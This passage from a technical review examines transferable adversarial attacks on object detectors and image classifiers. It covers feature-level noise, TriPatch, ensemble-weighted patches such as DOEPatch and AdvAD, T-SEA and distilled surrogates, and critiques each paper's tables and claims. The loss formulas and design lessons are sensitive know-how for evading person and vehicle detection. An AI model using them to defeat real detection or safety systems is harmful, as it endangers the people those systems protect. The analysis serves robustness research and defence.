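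Attacks on internal features avoid the head, but Ding and colleagues found that methods designed for classifiers worked poorly on detectors. A classifier mainly uses information from the whole image to choose a label. A detector has to locate things, so the strong activations in its backbone sit where the objects are, and they move roughly with the objects when the image is rotated or resized. Ding and colleagues built their attack on these two properties. It maximises

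$$L=\sum_i\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j\big(F_{ij}(T(\tilde x))-k\,F_{ij}(x)\big)^2,$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of $N_i$ activations at stage $i$ of the backbone, $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde x$ the altered one, and $T$ a random rotation, resizing and blur. With $k=3$, the loss drives down activations on the object and drives up those just around it. The attack is faint noise over the whole image, at most 5 steps out of 255 per pixel, and involves no patch.

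With Faster R-CNN as surrogate, seven held-out detectors had an average mAP of 0.058 (on a scale from 0 to 1) under this loss, against 0.130 under TOG, an attack that maximises the detector's training loss. Both used the same standard augmentation. Ding and colleagues conclude that TOG overfits the neck and head. Their table only partly supports this. A simpler feature attack, equivalent to setting $k=1$, did slightly worse than TOG on this surrogate (0.147), tied with it on Mask R-CNN and beat it on the other two surrogates, so attacking features is evidently not enough by itself. Random transformations also had a large effect, since removing them from the full attack raised the average mAP from 0.039 to 0.195.

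The contrast between local detectors and global classifiers can be exaggerated. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) starts from the observation that detecting one object often depends on the others in the scene. A detector might still find a pedestrian behind a patch because of the bicycle they are holding.

### When other parts of the detector compensate

Yan and colleagues designed TriPatch, published in April 2026, around this kind of compensation. They argue that if a patch attacks only the confidence score, the detector still places its boxes accurately and later processing can recover the person. If a patch attacks only the position of the box, the confidence stays high. They therefore minimise three losses together, which in simplified form are

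$$L_{\text{det}}=\operatorname{mean}_n\,c_n,\qquad L_{\text{iou}}=\operatorname{mean}_{n,m}\,\mathrm{IoU}(B_n,B^*_m)\,c_n,$$
$$L_{\text{nms}}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\mathrm{IoU}(B_i,B_j)-\tau}\big)\,c_i\,c_j.$$

Here $c_n$ is the confidence of predicted box $B_n$, $B^*_m$ is a true box, and $\tau$ is the overlap limit for non-maximum suppression, typically 0.5. The first loss lowers the confidence of boxes labelled "person", the second moves confident boxes away from the true ones, and the third acts on overlaps among the most confident boxes.

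The third loss doesn't have the effect that Yan and colleagues claim. They say it makes boxes more likely to suppress each other, but it falls when boxes overlap less, and boxes that overlap less survive non-maximum suppression. Mutual suppression couldn't hide a person anyway, because non-maximum suppression always keeps the highest-scoring box.

Lowering the confidences also reduces the formula's value more than separating the boxes does. For two boxes with an IoU of 0.9, the logarithm is 0.91. Moving them completely apart reduces it to 0.47, about half, while halving both confidences cuts the term to a quarter. All three losses contain the confidence, so they are less independent than their names suggest.

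An extract from the transfer table, with mAP in per cent on INRIA Person, is laid out here as printed:

| | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89 | 4.99 | 15.67 | 44.25 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.29 | 6.19 | 23.47 | 32.21 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.31 | 7.76 | 6.95 | 32.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.15 | 10.21 | 14.83 | 28.40 |

The labels and the text disagree about the axes, so the columns could be either targets or surrogates. Either way, the column matters far more than the row. This could be because some targets are fragile under every patch, which would give them a large $\|g_t\|$, or because some surrogates produce stronger patches. Neither explanation depends much on how well particular pairs match.

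Yan and colleagues also compare TriPatch with five earlier methods, and TriPatch gives the lowest mAP on all eight detectors. But its figures in that comparison come from the diagonal of the transfer table, so they are white-box results and not evidence of better transfer.

Removing any one of the three losses weakened the attack, but this ablation covered only YOLOv5 on INRIA Person. The result supports combining the losses on that detector. Showing that compensation explains failed transfer would require repeating the ablation on held-out detectors.

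TriPatch includes an appearance term that pulls the patch's average pixel value towards the middle of the range, close to the grey that Bayer and colleagues suspect detectors are sensitive to. Without a plain grey patch for comparison, we can't tell how much this term contributes to transfer.

### Features that models learn alike

The best-known explanation of successful transfer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$. It is robust if it stays useful under the worst change the attacker may make:

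$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature is predictive but easy for an attack to flip. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, robust or not, so two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features. An attack that flips those features in one model will also flip them in the other.

To show that such features predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a human, the whole training set looked mislabelled. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, new classifiers trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes. They still reached 43.7% when all the images in each class got the same wrong label, so that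 the visible content consistently indicated the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a dataset of this second kind, made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were also the ones that ordinary attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled more often. This is what we would expect if models share fragile features, though five architectures are a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer and that teach a new classifier nothing useful. Fragile features therefore can't be the cause of every adversarial example, but the examples that lack them also fail to transfer, which is consistent with shared fragile features causing transfer.

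More recent work suggests that the features need to be shared but not necessarily fragile. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, discourages it from using non-robust features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that attacks made on such models transfer better than attacks made on ordinary models, although they might be expected to transfer worse. It suggests this is because adversarially trained models depend on general, meaningful features that many other models also use, while ordinary models put weight on details such as feather textures and parts of the background. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because it comes from maps of which pixels influenced the classifier.

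The distinction matters for patches because the definition of robustness depends on $\Delta$, the set of changes the attacker may make. Ilyas and colleagues had small changes in mind. A patch can replace every pixel over a person's chest, and even a sensible feature such as "a torso is visible here" is not robust to a change that large. Patches could therefore transfer by exploiting features that a human would also use.

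### Shared backbones and shared data

Detectors could share features because they have the same backbone. Ding and colleagues' results are fairly direct evidence on this. The table below gives mAP for the TOG attack with VFNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, as the surrogate.

| Target | Backbone | Clean | Attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 0.623 | 0.046 | 7% |
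| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 0.584 | 0.105 | 18% |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 0.591 | 0.130 | 22% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 0.622 | 0.168 | 27% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.521 | 0.283 | 54% |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 0.717 | 0.405 | 56% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 0.656 | 0.372 | 57% |

The order follows the backbone closely. DETR lost the most, even though its head works quite differently from VFNet's. Grouping detectors by family, as most transfer studies do, can hide the backbone's effect. If the backbone matters this much, the label "transformer-based" is not very informative for a detector like DETR, which puts its transformer on top of a ResNet.

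Ding and colleagues used eight detectors that were all trained on COCO, so shared training data can't explain why some lost more performance than others. Shared pretraining might explain it, because developers usually start a ResNet backbone from published weights, and detectors with the same architecture may have started from the same ones.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026) tries to separate these factors in classifiers that spot deepfakes. It reports that a shared backbone had more influence under one attack, AA, while shared pretraining and training data had more influence under another, CW–EOT. CW–EOT averages over random transformations, as patch attacks do, so pretraining and data may matter more for patches than Ding and colleagues' noise attacks suggest. That is only a guess, since the deepfake classifiers don't draw boxes and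 the study didn't measure gradients or internal features.

*An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors* (Staff, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined how overlap in training data affects transfer. According to Bayer and colleagues' summary, the study trained detectors on disjoint sets of images and attacked them with TOG, and the attacks seemed to transfer better when the training data overlapped more.

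Attacks also transferred between the digit classifiers of Demontis and colleagues, which shared no training images, though the images came from the same collection. Bayer and colleagues cite work by Naseer and others in which an attack learned on paintings, cartoons or medical scans fooled classifiers of everyday photographs, so some weaknesses apparently don't depend even on the type of image.

### A common weakness or a covered person?

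A patch on a person always hides part of them, and Bayer and colleagues describe patches as suppressing detections "by covering parts of objects of interest". If a held-out detector misses the person, it may share a weakness with the surrogate, or it may miss them only because the patch covers their torso.

Ding and colleagues' noise doesn't cover anything, so its success on held-out detectors is good evidence that detectors share weaknesses. That success doesn't show that patches exploit the same weaknesses. Testing whether a patch does so requires at least a comparison with a plain control.

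Even the harm beyond the control depends on both quantities in the gradient formula, so a very sensitive target may lose many points to a poorly aligned patch. One correction is to divide that extra harm by the extra harm from a patch made for the target itself. In the matrix by Wu and colleagues, YOLOv3 lost 8 more points to the R50-C4 patch than to the grey control, and about 48 more to its own patch, so only about a sixth of the white-box effect carried over. R50-FPN lost 28.5 more points to the YOLOv2 patch than to the grey control, and 26.5 more to its own patch, a ratio slightly above 1.

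Unlike a cosine, this ratio can exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues saw this in some of their experiments on corrupted training data. They explain that a smoother surrogate can lead the optimiser to a better solution than the target's own gradients do. A ratio near 1 may therefore mean that two detectors have nearly the same weakness, or that the target's own patch was badly optimised.

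## What is gained by fitting one patch to several detectors?

The most direct way to optimize a patch for transfer is to include several detectors in the basic objective and search for a patch that lowers all their scores. Wu and colleagues included some such patches in their study. This ensemble attack is the baseline that model distillation has to beat, because an attacker who can distil several detectors into a student could also attack those detectors directly.

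Published averages often mix detectors that helped to make the patch with held-out ones, and only the held-out results measure transfer.

### The weighted sum

With $M$ surrogates, the attacker solves

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m L_m(\delta),$$

where $L_m$ is the patch loss on detector $m$, averaged over images and transformations as before, and $\alpha_m$ is that detector's weight. At each step, the attacker runs the images through every detector and moves the patch against the weighted sum of their gradients.

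Suppose each detector's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One part, of length 0.5, is the same for all detectors. The other, of length 0.87, is specific to that detector and perpendicular to the specific parts of the others. The cosine between any two detectors' gradients is then 0.25, so a unit step fitted to one detector lowers that detector's score by 1 and a held-out detector's score by 0.25.

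When the gradients of two detectors are added, the common parts point the same way and add up to 1. The private parts are at right angles, so they add up to only 1.22. The full sum has length 1.58. A unit step along it therefore moves 1/1.58 = 0.63 in the common direction and lowers a held-out detector's score by 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.32. For $n$ detectors with a common part of length $s$, the held-out drop is $s^2\sqrt{n}/\sqrt{1+(n-1)s^2}$.

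| Detectors in the ensemble | Drop on each member | Drop on a held-out detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The drop on a held-out detector cannot exceed 0.5, the length of the gradient component that all the detectors share, and the first few detectors added provide most of the gain. The drop on each detector used in fitting is smaller than if the patch were fitted to that detector alone, because the step no longer follows any one detector's gradient.

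Adding a detector can also make transfer worse. If a third surrogate has nothing in common with the first two or with the target, its gradient makes the summed gradient longer without helping on the target, and the held-out drop falls from 0.32 to 0.27.

### Equal weights and unequal losses

Equal weights give detectors equal influence only if their gradients have similar lengths. If one of the two losses in the example is 60 times as large as the other, the step follows that detector's gradient almost exactly, and the held-out drop returns to 0.25.

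Detectors' training losses can differ greatly in size. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, using faint changes to the whole image to make a detector mistake one object for another. They used each detector's own training loss, and YOLOv3's was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. With the two losses weighted equally, the smallest changes they tried succeeded on 91.5% of images for YOLOv3 and 27.9% for Faster R-CNN. Across five held-out detectors, the success rate averaged about 10%.

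They then set each weight to

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_j L_j}{N L_i},$$

with $N$ the number of surrogates, so that every product $\alpha_i L_i$ is the same. Success on YOLOv3 fell to 85.7%, but it rose to 71.1% on Faster R-CNN and to about 28% on the held-out detectors. Patch attacks usually lower confidence scores, which all lie between 0 and 1, so the imbalance should be milder. It doesn't disappear, though, because a loss that sums the scores of many boxes grows with the number of boxes a detector produces.

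Cai and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble. Average success on the five held-out detectors was 29% with one surrogate, 49% with two, 57% with three, 66% with four and 68% with five. The gains shrink, much as in the example, but the figures don't measure transfer alone, because the attacker could send the target up to five trial images and adjust the weights after each one. Without this feedback, the balanced pair averaged the 28% given above, no better than the single surrogate here. Much of the gain from one surrogate to two may therefore come from the trial images.

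### Min-max weights

In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same imbalance with patches. They fitted a patch to YOLOv3 and to a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, using INRIA Person. With equal weights, the patch lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 50.29% but left YOLOv3's at 82.66%, only slightly below the 85.95% it scored with random noise. They also tried four fixed weightings that favoured YOLOv3. The most extreme, with 95% of the weight on YOLOv3, reversed the imbalance, giving an AP of 40.25% on YOLOv3 and 76.45% on Faster R-CNN.

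Their alternative lets the weights change during the optimisation:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w-\frac{1}{K}\Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where the $K$ weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The attacker alternates between two steps, changing the patch to lower the total and then changing the weights to raise it. Weight therefore moves towards whichever detector the patch fools least. The second term pulls the weights back towards equality, with a strength set by $\gamma$. For two detectors, the best weight for the first is $\frac12+(L_1-L_2)/2\gamma$, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the losses are 0.8 and 0.3, the harder detector gets a weight of 0.75. With $\gamma$ near zero it would get all the weight, and with a very large $\gamma$ the weights would stay equal.

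This patch brought YOLOv3 to 45.09% and Faster R-CNN to 47.10%, and none of the five fixed weightings came close to that balance. Because detector losses aren't convex, a fixed weighting may not be able to produce the same patch. However, only five were tried, so a better one may still exist.

On held-out YOLOv2, AP was 59.64% under the min-max patch and between 69.88% and 78.41% under the fixed-weight patches. The choice of weights mattered much less when the ensemble was YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, with AP on held-out Faster R-CNN at 60.91% for min-max weights and 62.44% for fixed ones. Min-max weighting seems to help mainly when the detectors in the ensemble require different changes to the patch.

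YOLOv4 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone were held out from every ensemble. The table gives their AP in per cent. Results for patches fitted to several surrogates use min-max weights.

| Patch fitted to | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (control) | 91.67 | 83.37 |
| YOLOv3 | 84.97 | 85.82 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 86.61 | 78.16 |
| YOLOv2 | 49.49 | 73.83 |
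| YOLOv3 + Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 74.23 | 73.48 |
| YOLOv2 + YOLOv3 | 44.05 | 71.98 |
| YOLOv2 + YOLOv3 + Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 70.85 | 74.95 |

A patch fitted to both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN did better than a patch fitted to either one alone, by 11 points on YOLOv4 and 5 on the other Faster R-CNN. Fitting a patch to YOLOv3 as well as YOLOv2 also helped a little, by 5 and 2 points on the same two detectors.

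But adding Faster R-CNN to the two YOLO models made the patch 27 points weaker on YOLOv4 and no stronger on the other Faster R-CNN. We would expect the loss on YOLOv4 if Faster R-CNN shares little with the YOLO models and min-max weighting gives it a lot of weight because it is hard to fool. The lack of gain on the other Faster R-CNN is more surprising, though the two versions have different backbones, and shared backbones seem to matter a lot for transfer.

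A patch fitted to YOLOv2 alone beat one fitted to all three surrogates on both held-out detectors, so which surrogate was used mattered more than how many. How the attacker uses a surrogate also matters. The patch that Thys and colleagues made for YOLOv2, which later papers call AdvPatch, left YOLOv4 at 65.46%, 16 points higher than Tan and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch did. That difference is three times the gain from adding YOLOv3.

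Tan and colleagues also printed the three ensemble patches on T-shirts and tested each on 160 images taken from 2 to 4 metres away. The patch fitted to YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 had the highest attack success rate on all five detectors. On the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN, it reached 21.25%, compared with 13.75% and 16.87% for the two patches fitted to that detector. On the held-out detectors, it reached 30.62% (YOLOv4) and 15.62% (the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN). They didn't print a random pattern or a single-detector patch for comparison, so these rates don't show what the ensemble contributed. At 8 to 10 metres, none of the shirts affected YOLOv2.

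Ensemble patches may also be useful to defenders. Tan and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 after adding some of their patched images to its training data, then tested it on another group's patch. AP rose from 55.63% to 66.25% when the added images contained the patch fitted to the two YOLO models, and to 89.34% when they contained the patch fitted to all three detectors. But on a different, less conspicuous patch, all the retrained versions scored 3 to 10 points lower than the original YOLOv3.

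### Imitating an ensemble with one detector

It can be hard to find several good surrogates for the same task, and each one adds computation to every step. Huang, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the patterned clothing) instead use a single detector in *T-SEA* (2022) and vary the rest of the setup.

They start from a standard result in learning theory. With probability at least $1-\sigma$, a trained model's error on new data is bounded by

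$$R\le \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\log c+\log(1/\sigma)}{N}},$$

where $\hat R$ is its error on the training data, $N$ the number of training examples and $c$ a measure of the model's complexity. They then swap the roles. The patch is now the thing being trained, and both the images and the detectors are its training data. More images or detectors should help by raising $N$, and a simpler patch should help by lowering $c$.

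T-SEA imitates all three. It varies the images with small rotations, crops and colour changes. It varies the detector with ShakeDrop, a technique for networks built from residual blocks, which add a computed correction $F(z)$ to their input $z$. ShakeDrop replaces the usual output $z+F(z)$ by

$$z+(\beta+\alpha-\beta\alpha)\,F(z),$$

where $\beta$ is randomly 0 or 1 and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. If $\beta=1$, the block works normally. If $\beta=0$, the correction is scaled by $\alpha$, so it may vanish or double. The average scale is still 1, but the patch faces a slightly different network at every step. Finally, T-SEA varies the patch by blanking out a random square of it during training, which stops the attack from depending on one small area.

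The theory is more a motivation than a guarantee, because the bound assumes independent examples and the altered networks are all versions of one detector, with the same training data and the same rule for assigning boxes. In the gradient example, they would vary the part of the gradient specific to that detector without adding the parts specific to other detectors.

The measured gains are nevertheless large. With YOLOv5 as the surrogate, seven held-out detectors averaged 48.25% mAP against AdvPatch and 19.59% against T-SEA. T-SEA also beat AdvPatch with each of the other seven surrogates, lowering average mAP by 14 to 32 points more.

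Much of this improvement comes from better ordinary training rather than from imitating an ensemble. Huang, Chen and colleagues first changed AdvPatch's learning-rate schedule and used a smaller patch during training. With YOLOv2 as surrogate, these two changes lowered the held-out average from 36.46% to 16.59%, and the three kinds of variation then lowered it to 9.16%. So the two changes account for nearly three quarters of the improvement. For comparison, a plain white patch left the same detectors at about 74%.

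Their ablation on YOLOv5 is harder to interpret. Blanking out part of the patch lowered the held-out average by 16 points, ShakeDrop by 9 and the image changes by 6. But the starting point, labelled as the improved baseline, has the same two scores as AdvPatch elsewhere in the paper. If that starting point is really AdvPatch, the 29-point gain from the full method again includes the effect of the better training.

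Cao and colleagues illustrate their warning about mAP with a T-SEA patch that lowers mAP almost to zero, even though the detector still draws at least one box on every person.

T-SEA's tests didn't include a true ensemble, so they don't show whether varying one detector works as well as adding a second. They didn't include a transformer-based detector either, and ShakeDrop can't be applied to one directly.

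### Adaptive weights

The most recent ensemble method is AdvAD, which Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, published in April. For each detector, it multiplies the average object confidence by a classification loss and adds a penalty for abrupt changes of colour. It also borrows T-SEA's trick of blanking out part of the patch. The weights start equal and change at each step by

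$$\alpha_m\leftarrow\alpha_m-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial\alpha_m},$$

after which the attacker rescales them. If the total is the weighted sum of the losses, the derivative is just $L_m$, so the detector with the largest loss loses the most weight. Suppose two detectors have losses of 0.8 and 0.2, equal weights and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. The weights become 0.42 and 0.48, or 0.47 and 0.53 after rescaling. If the losses stayed the same, the second detector would eventually get all the weight.

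DOEPatch moves the weights in the opposite direction. The right direction depends on why a loss is large. Reducing a detector's weight restores the balance if its loss is simply on a larger scale, as YOLOv3's was for Cai and colleagues, but it means giving up on fooling the detector if the patch hasn't yet done so. AdvAD's rule can't distinguish between these cases. Zhu and colleagues criticise DOEPatch for taking too little account of how detectors work, but they don't test against it.

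The rule made almost no difference. On YOLOv5, mAP was 23.61% with the rule and 23.90% without it. The corresponding figures were 29.27% and 29.66% on Faster R-CNN, and 32.08% and 32.18% on SSD. Zhu and colleagues report only one figure per setting, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

### AdvAD on unseen detectors

Zhu and colleagues made their patches on INRIA Person and tested them on COCO and Pascal VOC, with YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN as the detectors. Each pair of surrogates leaves one detector unseen. The table compares the unseen detector's mAP on COCO under the pair's patch with its mAP under AdvPatch, which they made on YOLOv5 alone.

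| AdvAD surrogates | Unseen detector | AdvAD | AdvPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 + Faster R-CNN | SSD | 32.08 | 37.47 |
| YOLOv5 + SSD | Faster R-CNN | 33.87 | 33.57 |
| Faster R-CNN + SSD | YOLOv5 | 28.15 | 25.24 (not held out) |

AdvAD fits one patch to both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. On SSD, which was not used in the fitting, it did 5.4 points better than AdvPatch. SSD scored 52.07% with a plain white patch as the control. AdvPatch lowered that score by 14.6 points, and AdvAD lowered it by 20. On Pascal VOC, AdvAD's advantage over AdvPatch was only 2.5 points.

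A patch fitted to both YOLOv5 and SSD worked no better against Faster R-CNN than one fitted to YOLOv5 alone. A patch fitted to SSD and Faster R-CNN worked well against YOLOv5, coming within 3 points of a patch fitted to YOLOv5 itself. However, there is no patch fitted to SSD or Faster R-CNN alone to compare it with, so it is unclear whether using two detectors helped.

Oddly, YOLOv5 performed better (33.09%) under the patch fitted to YOLOv5 and SSD than under the patch fitted to Faster R-CNN and SSD. SSD scored only 21.00% under the first patch, so the optimisation may have concentrated on SSD rather than YOLOv5. AdvAD's weighting rule would encourage this, but Zhu and colleagues tested removing the rule only for their chosen pair of detectors, where it made little difference.

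Using all three surrogates gave the lowest average, 27.65%, compared with 28.32% for the chosen pair. The lower figure does not measure transfer to unseen detectors, because the patch was fitted to all three.

Even the 5.4-point gain on SSD may not come from the second surrogate, because AdvAD and AdvPatch also differ in their loss, their image changes and the blanking of the patch. The comparison of ensembles doesn't include a control that runs AdvAD's full procedure with YOLOv5 alone. Some of the other components do affect the results on SSD. Removing the blanking made the patch 1 point weaker there, while removing the classification loss made it 1.8 points stronger. Zhu and colleagues conclude that every component contributes, but this isn't true on SSD, the only detector that tests transfer.

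Dimitriu and colleagues report a larger gain. Their truck texture, fitted to versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, lowered AP50 to 0.097, more than 50% below the AP50 for textures fitted to one model. This headline figure doesn't separate results on the three surrogates from results on other detectors, so it can't be compared with AdvAD's result on SSD.

### Why T-SEA did worse than AdvPatch

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, which used YOLOv5 as the surrogate for both patches, T-SEA was weaker than AdvPatch on all three detectors and both datasets. On COCO, for example, SSD scored 40.06% under T-SEA and 37.47% under AdvPatch. In T-SEA's own tests with the same surrogate, T-SEA was stronger on SSD, which scored 30.78% under T-SEA and 50.73% under AdvPatch.

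The change of images alone doesn't explain this. Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested their patch on COCO images containing people, and T-SEA still led, with a held-out average of 38.87% against 52.54%.

A more likely cause is that the two groups measured different things. T-SEA tests only on people and treats a detector's output on the clean image as the truth. Zhu and colleagues average over all 80 COCO classes, so hiding every person would lower mAP only slightly. Their table mostly measures how a patch trained on images of people affects the detection of other objects, such as buses, chairs and dogs. T-SEA's improvements may not carry over to those objects. T-SEA also trains with a smaller patch size, which may be a disadvantage if the test uses a different size.

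Yan and colleagues, who work at the same university as Zhu and colleagues, offer some support for this explanation. In their tests on people in INRIA Person, T-SEA beat AdvPatch on six of eight detectors. But four of their AdvPatch scores are identical to those in the T-SEA paper, which suggests that they copied them. Their T-SEA scores mostly show a much weaker attack than that paper reports. On YOLOv5, for example, T-SEA left an mAP of 8.76% in their test and 1.37% in its own paper. Differences in implementation may therefore also explain part of the reversal.

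### Simulated and printed tests of AdvAD

Zhu and colleagues also tested AdvAD in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They put patches on the backs and sides of trucks, took pictures from several viewpoints and ran a detector on the pictures. They report misplaced boxes and false detections, though a detector can make either error and still detect the truck. They also infer a larger drop in mAP, but they show only example images.

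They then photographed printed images that already contained the patch, and placed printed patches in real indoor and outdoor scenes with vehicles and people. They claim consistently high success rates but again give no figures. These tests show that the patch can work after printing in some scenes, but they can't show how often it works or whether the second surrogate helped.

### The cost of more surrogates

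Every surrogate adds a pass through another network at each step, and its activations take up memory. Zhu and colleagues used two detectors instead of three for this reason, and Cao and colleagues limit their attacker to one surrogate because finding and training surrogates takes a lot of resources. Once trained, a distilled student would need only one pass per step.

Selective ensembles reduce computation by using different surrogates at different steps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, collected 20 image classifiers and drew four at random for each step. They made small changes to whole images and tested them on eight held-out models. A standard attack succeeded 72.6% of the time with a fixed set of four, 88.4% with the changing set of four, and 93.2% with all 20, which took five times as much computation as using four. Across eight variants of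 the attack, the changing set beat the fixed one by 8.5 points on average, but by only 3 points when the underlying attack was already strong.

The variety of the models mattered as well as their number. Four classifiers of different designs, all used at every step, gave 78.5%, compared with 65.6% to 76.5% for four of the same design. Enlarging the pool helped a lot up to about 20 models and less after that.

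Yang and colleagues also compared random selection with four more elaborate ensemble methods, each using a fixed set of four models. Random selection had a higher success rate (88.4% against 73.2% to 80.4%) and took less time. For classifiers, using more models helped more than combining a few in a more elaborate way. The equal-weight results from Cai and colleagues and from Tan and colleagues suggest that weighting may matter more for detectors, whose losses are less alike.

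The same study provides a rough check on the gradient example. It found an average cosine of about 0.006 between the gradients of different classifiers, far below the 0.25 assumed in the example. At that value, a single small step should hardly transfer, yet the finished attacks transferred very well. The example explains why each extra surrogate helps less than the last, but it can't predict how much a real ensemble will gain.

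Yang and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their attack took ten steps per image. Patch optimisation takes far more steps and averages over many images, so the benefit of changing the surrogates could be larger or smaller for detectors.

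## Can several models be distilled into one better surrogate?

Distillation would replace the surrogates of an ensemble attack with a single student that imitates all of them, so each step of the attack would take less computation. The student might even be a better surrogate than the ensemble if it learns mainly what its teachers have in common. The evidence so far comes from attacks that fool image classifiers by making small changes to the whole image. No one appears to have published a test of a patch made on a detector distilled from several others.

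### How a student could beat its teachers

In the earlier gradient example, averaging four surrogates' gradients keeps their shared part at 0.5 and shrinks the parts private to each to a combined length of 0.43, which gives a drop of 0.38 on a held-out model. A student whose gradient matched the average exactly would give the same drop and be faster to run.

The student can do better than the ensemble only if it imitates its teachers imperfectly. If it keeps the whole shared part but only half of the private parts, the drop on a held-out model rises to 0.46. A small student might do this because it lacks the capacity to copy every teacher's private part. But the student's own design also adds a private part. If that part has length 0.43, the drop falls to 0.36, slightly below the ensemble's.

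If the hypothesis is right, attacks optimized on the student should work less well against the teachers than the ensemble attack does, but better against models not used in training. However, matching the teachers' outputs doesn't guarantee matching their gradients, since two models can agree on every training image but respond differently to small changes in it.

### Soft labels from a single teacher

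In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) trained each student from only one teacher, usually a network of the same architecture, and compared it with an ordinary network trained on hard labels. Because each student had only one teacher, any gain over the ordinary network can't come from what several teachers have in common.

On CIFAR-10, soft labels alone barely improved transfer. Attacks made with an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate fooled a DenseNet-121 on 73.0% of images, compared with 74.1% for a distilled ResNet-18. The teacher was so confident about its own training images that its soft labels hardly differed from hard ones. Yang, Xiao and Yu therefore used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and had the teacher label the result. The teacher is less confident about an image that is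 part dog and part truck, so its probabilities contain more information. With these labels, the success rate rose to 90.7%.

CutMix alone doesn't explain the gain. On photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, attacks made with an ordinary ResNet-18 succeeded 60.4% of the time on average against nine targets, six of them with defences. Training the surrogate with CutMix and its standard labels, which give only the proportions of the two mixed images, lowered this to 52.0%. Training with CutMix and the teacher's labels raised it to 78.3%. The two CutMix surrogates differ only in their labels, so the teacher's probabilities account for the 26-point difference between them here.

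The same study paired students and teachers of different designs. The table gives the average success rate on the nine targets, in per cent.

| Student | No teacher | ResNet-18 teacher | DenseNet-121 teacher | MobileNetV2 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.4 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 50.9 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

Every student did better than the same network trained without a teacher. The best teacher always had a different architecture from the student, which fits the idea that mixing designs helps. A good teacher doesn't have to be a good surrogate, though. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, was the weakest surrogate when trained without a teacher, but it was the best teacher for ResNet-18.

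Because of these gains, a study with several teachers needs a one-teacher student as a control. Without it, nobody can tell how much of an improvement comes from combining models and how much from soft labels.

### Four teachers and one student

In *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2023), Yang, Guo and colleagues distilled four classifiers into one. Two of the teachers, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. The other two are Swin-T, a transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention in the usual sense. The researchers used CIFAR-10 and let each pixel change by at most 8 steps out of 255.

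With a ResNet-18 as the student, the average success rate on four unseen classifiers rose from 61% to 80%. The gain was largest on ViT-S, a transformer, where the success rate rose from 37% to 62%. The baseline was a ready-made ResNet-18, while the student had up to 600 passes through the training data, so differences in training may account for part of the gain.

The student's first loss compares its probabilities $S_k$ with those of each teacher $T_i$:

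$$L_{\text{KD}}=\sum_i\sum_k S_k\log\frac{S_k}{T_{i,k}}.$$

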